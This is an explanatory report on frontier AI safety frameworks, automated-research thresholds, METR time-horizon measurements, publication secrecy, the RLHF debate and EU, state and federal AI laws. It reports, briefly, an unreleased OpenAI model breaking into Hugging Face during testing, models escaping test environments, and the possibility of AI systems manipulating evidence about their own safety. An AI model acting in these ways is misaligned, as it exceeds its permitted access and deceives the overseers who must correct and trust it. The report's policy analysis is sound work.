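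This argument depends on how much good the careful company does by staying at the frontier, and the company judging this also profits from continuing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, adds that the earlier promises were never quite as firm as many readers believed, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

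Under its current policy, Anthropic must assess in regular Risk Reports the absolute level of risk that remains from its own models, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because others would do so anyway, it must explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. The total risk may still grow under these rules.

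Anthropic also makes stricter commitments in certain competitive situations for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary. Neither commitment applies if a less careful competitor is close behind, which may well be the most common situation, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

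These clauses may soon matter because Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). OpenAI also addressed competition in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same month, which proposed a starting point for safety standards that AI companies would share. Shared standards would weaken the excuse that a competitor will release a dangerous model anyway, provided the companies that most need them sign up.

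### Models that only the company uses

A model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was a conduct risk rather than a downstream effect. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

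OpenAI's framework covers AI agents that only employees use, if the agents are a substantial advance on earlier systems. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a model at the Critical level in any category needs safeguards during development. But most of the process leads up to a deployment, and the break-in happened during a test.

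On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but allowed some Astra training that met stricter security requirements. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on whether those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

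OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now check the internal activity of its more capable models whenever they use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

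Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models, but they cover an internal model only if it could pose risks from sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses such risks, so employees may already be using the model when outsiders first read about it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from some kinds of misaligned behaviour more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use, so a rule that applied only from release would miss the more likely source.

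Google DeepMind also expanded its oversight of internal use in the version that introduced manipulation.

### Why the lists are short

OpenAI argues that a high bar for tracking risks ensures that the most severe ones get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal effects.

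Limiting a framework to specific risks has practical value. Crossing a threshold can delay a profitable product, so staff need to know what would count as crossing it. They can test whether a model helps someone build a known weapon more easily than whether it changes public opinion. If a framework included every harm to society, almost every model would exceed some threshold, and executives might come to treat exceeding one as routine.

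Choosing risks by measurability may lead companies to track what they can measure instead of what matters most. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but its tests focus on AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess. OpenAI applied measurability more strictly when it moved nuclear weapons to its research list. Anthropic's approach has the advantage of keeping a risk in the policy even when tests don't yet cover it.

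Some independent critics worry more about how companies handle the risks they do track. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 assessment, welcomed the attention to misbehaving models inside the company and found the new structure more sensible. But the assessment did not consider the framework much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. It also raised the concern that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. A persuasion category with equally vague requirements might have added little protection.

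GovAI saw value in Anthropic's Risk Reports but raised the concern that other companies might follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another 2026 assessment, judged version 3.1 an improvement overall, partly because it requires stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminals who might steal a model. The assessment criticised the framework's thin governance section and the company's reliance on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

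When AI companies use outside reviewers, the review rarely covers which risks the companies choose to track. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not cover the results. Anthropic must also get a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information from its public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a public or private review of all or part of any report. External reviewers can disagree with Anthropic's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risks it has identified, but they cannot make the company add a new risk.

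## AI that speeds up AI research, and company rules on publishing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track one risk that is close to capability advancement, namely AI systems speeding up AI research. A model can cross a threshold for this risk without anyone misusing it. The concern is that AI systems will improve faster than people can make them safe.

These thresholds cover only what a model contributes to research. The company also contributes to the field when it publishes a method or releases a product that rivals hurry to match. Those contributions fall mostly under the company's publication rules, which outsiders know much less about.

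### The thresholds for automated research

The OpenAI levels below date from April 2025 and the Google DeepMind levels from September 2025.

| Company and level | What counts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of progress | Monitors its AI development closely, strengthens security, tests its models' alignment and reports on all of this |
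| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strengthens security against theft |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthens security and reviews the safety case before large-scale internal use |
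| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Does the same, with stricter security |

OpenAI's test of sustained speed would give a late warning. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for three months, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress before it could confirm the speedup. OpenAI might notice a superhuman research scientist sooner, but it would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

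Anthropic can act earlier because its test covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a developer normally gains a factor of 3 a year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from more efficient algorithms, or 9 in total. Doubling the rate would mean a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in one year.

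In the example, if computing power still grew by a factor of 3, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. Algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 27 (81 / 3), or 3 × 3 × 3, instead of 3.

Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration. More staff, more computing power and general gains in productivity do not count as automation.

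Like OpenAI's self-improvement category, the threshold therefore leaves out methods that human researchers invent, even one that doubled the pace of progress. Treating human and AI research differently makes sense because AI that improves AI can cause further acceleration, while a human discovery may give a single boost. But Anthropic set the threshold partly because fast progress could make other threats, such as help with biological weapons, develop very quickly, and that danger would be the same whoever invented the method.

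At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Its planned measures do not include a limit on the speed of research. For the industry as a whole, it recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. It also warns that AI systems may by then produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

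### What a time horizon measures

To judge whether AI could speed up research, developers and outside evaluators need to measure what it can do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

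METR first pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

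When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of eight hours and b = 1, the chance rises to 80% on tasks that take two hours. The same model therefore has a much shorter horizon if its user needs reliable results.

In March 2025 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The faster doubling raises the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 10.

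The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, which models usually finish much faster. METR's tasks are self-contained, so the human times are closer to those of a new recruit who doesn't know the project, and a model with this horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in 27 hours. Models also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

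The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

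The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

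Judgment is harder to measure, and it matters for automated research because someone has to choose what to study. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its own employees give its models. These results suggest that models are not yet ready to replace a research team, but they can still speed up its work.

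### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure this effect at Anthropic, where it interviewed staff and studied internal data from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

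The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which could explain the difference.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI explains 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2), which falls short of Anthropic's twofold threshold even though the overall pace has doubled. The inputs are too uncertain for this calculation to settle anything.

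People with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that, by November, the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The measured acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range to show whether a company is above or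 below 2.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", or was close to replacing its research staff. The next day it told investors it had determined that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are consistent, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall pace. But people who read only the system card would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

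Outside review has improved the evidence. METR (2026) examined the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

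Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research, which produces still better models. The recent doubling suggests that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet stopped this loop, but Davidson thinks it still could.

### The company's effect on the field

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry but that "being ahead also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). None of the thresholds measures this effect. Anthropic could in principle estimate how much a new product had led competitors to spend on similar models, but its policy does not require it to.

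Anthropic planned in an October roadmap to have a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In a November essay, Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human researchers.

On 30 November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause may reduce pressure on rivals to respond, and it keeps the models from people who would misuse them. It does not by itself slow research inside the company, where staff can use unreleased models to build the next ones.

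### From staged release to secrecy

OpenAI made the first widely discussed attempt to hold back a language model for safety reasons. In February 2019, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version and withheld the training code and data. It released larger versions in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

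The absence of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that the danger was small. The delay also had limited effect, because two researchers from Brown University built and released a similar model in August.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 addressed misuse, not capability advancement. The company published a paper at the start, so other laboratories could immediately learn that a larger model trained on more text could do many tasks without special training for each. That lesson probably contributed more to later AI systems than the withheld files would have.

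In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI systems more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Publishing safety methods while withholding capability methods is consistent with this approach, but requires being able to tell the two apart.

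By 2023 the leading companies were also withholding research for commercial reasons. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers faced a six-month delay before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and needed approval from several colleagues. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer papers now. The rules were reportedly meant to protect Google's competitive position, but some researchers also said it had become harder to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad.

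Commercial secrecy and caution about capabilities often both lead a company to withhold a method, since the methods most valuable to rivals are usually those that improve models most. But a company protecting its profits will use the method itself as soon as it can, while one worried about the pace of AI has a reason to delay using it too. The first has a reason to publish once the method loses its commercial value, and the second once publication becomes safer. A company worried only about safety would also have no reason to hide results that embarrassed it.

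Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 at a commercial cost, which is some evidence of a safety motive. The motive for its current redactions is less clear. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation could fit either intellectual property or public safety, which Anthropic's policy lists as separate grounds for redaction.

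The redactions also make review harder. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but they can't see most of the evidence for it, because that evidence might speed up other people's research. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting external reviewers see nearly everything and asking them to judge whether its redactions are reasonable. METR was also free to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. But reviewers see the material after the research is done, and they don't decide which methods the company may develop or publish.

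Methods spread despite secrecy at a few companies. Developers such as DeepSeek still publish detailed reports with their models, and employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A company can also withhold a result for reasons unrelated to AI capability, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic methods in December 2026.

### Capability side effects of safety research

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, asks researchers to report whether work intended to improve safety also makes AI more capable in general. It accepts that some side effects are unavoidable, but says a project should improve safety more than it improves general abilities, and that researchers should explain why they think theirs does.

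A team could test whether a safety method also advances capabilities by measuring its effects on both. Suppose two methods each halve a model's rate of dangerous answers, but the first leaves its mathematics and coding scores unchanged while the second raises them by ten points. Both make the current model safer, but the second also brings more capable models closer, and companies would probably adopt it even without a safety benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prioritize the first.

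This proposal requires much less foresight than a general forecast of harm, because researchers can run standard ability tests before they publish. It also covers work that other reviewers are likely to welcome. Its weakness is that a safety test may measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety and ability scores across many models and found that scores on several common safety tests largely tracked ability. A team could therefore report a large safety gain when it had mostly built a stronger model.

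The ratio can also mislead. A method with a large side effect on capabilities may still be worth publishing if other companies already have something similar, or if it solves a safety problem that would otherwise go unsolved.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People choose the better of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to make AI follow human intentions that are hard to write down as rules.

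Training on human feedback also made language models much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Models trained this way were also more truthful and somewhat less toxic. Later that year OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money into AI.

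Critics argue that RLHF advanced capabilities more than safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika count following clear instructions and being helpful among general capabilities, so Ouyang and colleagues' finding that people preferred a smaller model to GPT-3 would appear on their form as a large side effect. A defender could reply that the smaller model was no better at reasoning than GPT-3, and that people preferred it because it did what they asked, which was the purpose of the research.

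Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies would probably have soon found other ways to make their models useful, and that researchers needed a simple working method before they could study how to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily judge. The first argument, about what would have happened without RLHF, has some support from the 2022 experiments, in which training a model on examples of good answers alone gave part of the improvement. The experiments do not show how long the delay would have been or how safety researchers would have used the extra time.

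Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may have had a larger effect later. Developers now train models on mathematics and coding problems with a similar procedure that uses an automatic check instead of human ratings, and Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with driving progress in both subjects. It is unclear how much of this progress is due to RLHF, since reinforcement learning is much older. A report on side effects written in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, would almost certainly have missed this later effect.

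## Laws on frontier AI and the risks they define

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily, but the European Union and several US states now require the largest developers to assess and manage severe risks. Companies can review more than this legal minimum, which legislators have kept narrow by exempting some research and limiting which harms count. None of these laws restricts how fast AI may improve, although a draft bill in the US Congress would let the government do so.

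### The EU's exemptions for research

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A university's model for studying how neural networks store facts could stay exempt indefinitely under Article 2(6), while a company's prototype chatbot is exempt under Article 2(8) only until its launch.

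EU legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that they wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. But a company that tests a system in real-world conditions can't rely on the exemption in Article 2(8). A commercial chatbot that scientists use isn't exempt either, because its developer didn't build it solely for research. If a research project leads to a product, the Act applies to the product once it is on sale.

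The Act regulates systems and models, not methods. Someone who publishes a better way to train models therefore has no duties under it, even without an exemption.

The exemptions fit awkwardly with the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that harm from them could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it, which may happen before training ends. It must also assess risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use. A company that plans to sell such a model must therefore start preparing at a stage that Article 2(8) otherwise exempts.

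It is less clear whether the Act applies if a company never sells the model and uses it only to automate its own AI research. The company could argue that the model is not on the market, or that its sole purpose is scientific research. According to the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a preamble only guides interpretation and can't create a duty by itself. If either argument succeeded, the Act would not cover some of the models that speed up AI progress the most.

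### Required and optional risks in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

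Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and economic security. But a company has to assess such a risk in full only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. It could consider slow job loss, decide that it doesn't fit the definition of a systemic risk, and not assess it further.

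OpenAI probably added harmful manipulation to its document for regulators because of the Code, since California's law has no such category.

The Code treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Faster AI progress is not one of the four required risks, but it matters under the Code if it could lead to a harm such as loss of control. The Code does not list methods that human researchers invent.

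### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They did so through *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which replaced most of the original text.

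Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Both laws define that term the same way.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The same |
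| Information already public | Excluded | Excluded |
| Acts by other people | No separate rule | The developer may argue that someone else is responsible |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited institutions in the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

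These conditions exclude many harms. If a model helped with two separate poison attacks that each killed 30 people, neither would reach the minimum, because the law counts each incident separately. If a cyberattack cut a company's market value by $40 billion but did little other damage, the loss would not count, because both states exclude lost equity value. Mass persuasion and gradual job loss fall outside all three categories.

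California legislators knew about these other harms. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that large-scale AI persuasion could undermine democratic institutions and called the potential implications for jobs and inequality "profound". But the committee explained the bill's scope by marginal risk, the risk that AI models create beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. A group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had advised legislators to consider this. The committee reasoned that each of the three listed abilities would previously have required expert knowledge.

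### A model that repeats a library book

Under both state laws, a developer doesn't have to count the risk from a model's answer if anyone can get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. For example, a user might ask for instructions on making a poison gas, and the model might repeat an old manual from a public library almost word for word. The developer could leave out that risk even if the user could kill 60 people with the instructions.

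The result probably changes if the model does more than repeat the book, for example by correcting its mistakes, combining it with recent journal articles and adapting the steps to the equipment in the user's garage. Each fact could still be public, but the combined advice would not be available in a similar form anywhere else. The Assembly committee made much the same distinction between a search engine that helps someone find information about deadly pathogens and a model that synthesises this information and guides the user through making a pathogen.

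A summary or translation would be harder to classify. A developer could say that a faithful summary has the same content as the original, while a regulator could answer that an amateur would find a clear two-page version of a 400-page manual much more useful.

This is a counterfactual test, and it works best when the information is easy to find. A manual that appears on the first page of search results gives an attacker the same help as the model. If the only copy is in a library basement, most attackers would never find it, but it still counts as publicly accessible because the laws' test is whether the information is available, regardless of how long someone would need to find it.

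The public source must be something other than an AI model, so a company can't exclude an answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. But if someone posts the rival's answer on an ordinary website, the company could argue that the information is now public. If that argument succeeded, publication would remove the risk from the company's assessment, much as it removes technology from US export controls.

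### Harm by other people

Both states' laws can cover harm that a human attacker caused. The weapons category concerns models that help someone else, and a developer must count a risk if its model would "materially contribute" to the harm. In this respect the state laws are broader than the Common Rule.

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a stricter rule for harm caused through another person's actions. The harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The final law has no such test. It only preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible.

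That argument would rarely defeat a penalty under the RAISE Act, because the Act penalizes conduct such as failing to publish or follow a framework, or failing to report an incident. A company that hid an incident has broken the law regardless of who caused the harm. The argument could matter more in a lawsuit over the harm itself, but such a suit would have to rest on another law, since the RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue for violations.

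### Universities and unreleased models

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A company's own researchers aren't exempt, even if they do the same experiments. The bill's findings include praise for the state's universities but no specific reason for the exemption.

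California has no equivalent exemption for a university that trains a model above the threshold, but few universities are likely to need one. The Assembly committee noted that academic institutions lack the computing power to do research at the scale of large developers.

Both states are clearer than the EU about models that only their developer uses. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to a state office, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. An earlier version of California's bill would have made the internal assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement in response to objections.

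The duty to report incidents is narrower. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report its model's 2026 break-in at Hugging Face if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive OpenAI in that way.

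### Why the state laws are narrow

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much broader. It would have required shutdown plans and outside audits, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the later focus on transparency as partly a response to the controversy over the bill.

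SB 53 still applies only to the largest models. Legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. They also made concessions to the bill's opponents, which according to the Assembly committee included the exclusions for public information, lost equity value and lawful federal activity. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

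A more efficient training method can bring an equally capable model below the computing threshold, as it can with the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Such a discovery can reduce what the laws cover, even though no reviewer has to examine it. The Assembly committee recognised this problem. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

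The main criticism of the transparency approach is that companies still decide how much safety is enough. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards but doesn't set a standard for either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations told US Senate leaders in September that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits.

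Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a company has broken its promises, which readers of a published framework usually can't. But requiring audits doesn't by itself expand the list of harms a company must assess.

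### Limits on the pace of progress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three major proposals in Congress that would give the federal government more direct power. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

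| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Representative Trahan | Senator Schiff |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards, with power to block release | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal standards | Approval before any release |
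| Direct limits on pace | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors released it on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. As Hashim and colleagues point out, CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

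This is the only one of the three that would regulate capability advancement directly. CAISI could limit the speed of development without first showing that a faster model had helped an attacker.

Whether CAISI limited capabilities or inputs would matter a great deal. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, for a total of 9. If CAISI limited only the growth in computing power, to a factor of 3, and automated research raised the contribution of algorithms to 9, the total would be 27. To keep the total at 9, CAISI would have to stop computing power from growing at all.

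A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but a company accused of breaking it could reasonably dispute the finding. Even METR, with access to internal data, could not measure Anthropic's acceleration precisely. CAISI would probably need to combine the two kinds of limit and check them often.

It would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, warns that a similar system would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. The paper adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

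The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act emphasise outside control more than pace. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and attack other companies' systems. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says developers should show that they have "done their homework" before wide release.

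The other two bills reflect different views of what government can do well. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a supporter, argued that AI moves too fast for detailed rules and that accountable, competing verifiers would adapt better (Capitol Releases). Trahan's revised version keeps this lighter approach. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to Congress's failure to regulate social media and calls for independent monitors inside AI companies.

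An earlier draft related to the FRONTIER Act would have closed one gap in the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Under that definition, the two poison attacks that each killed 30 people might have counted together. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also didn't require anyone to have been hurt.

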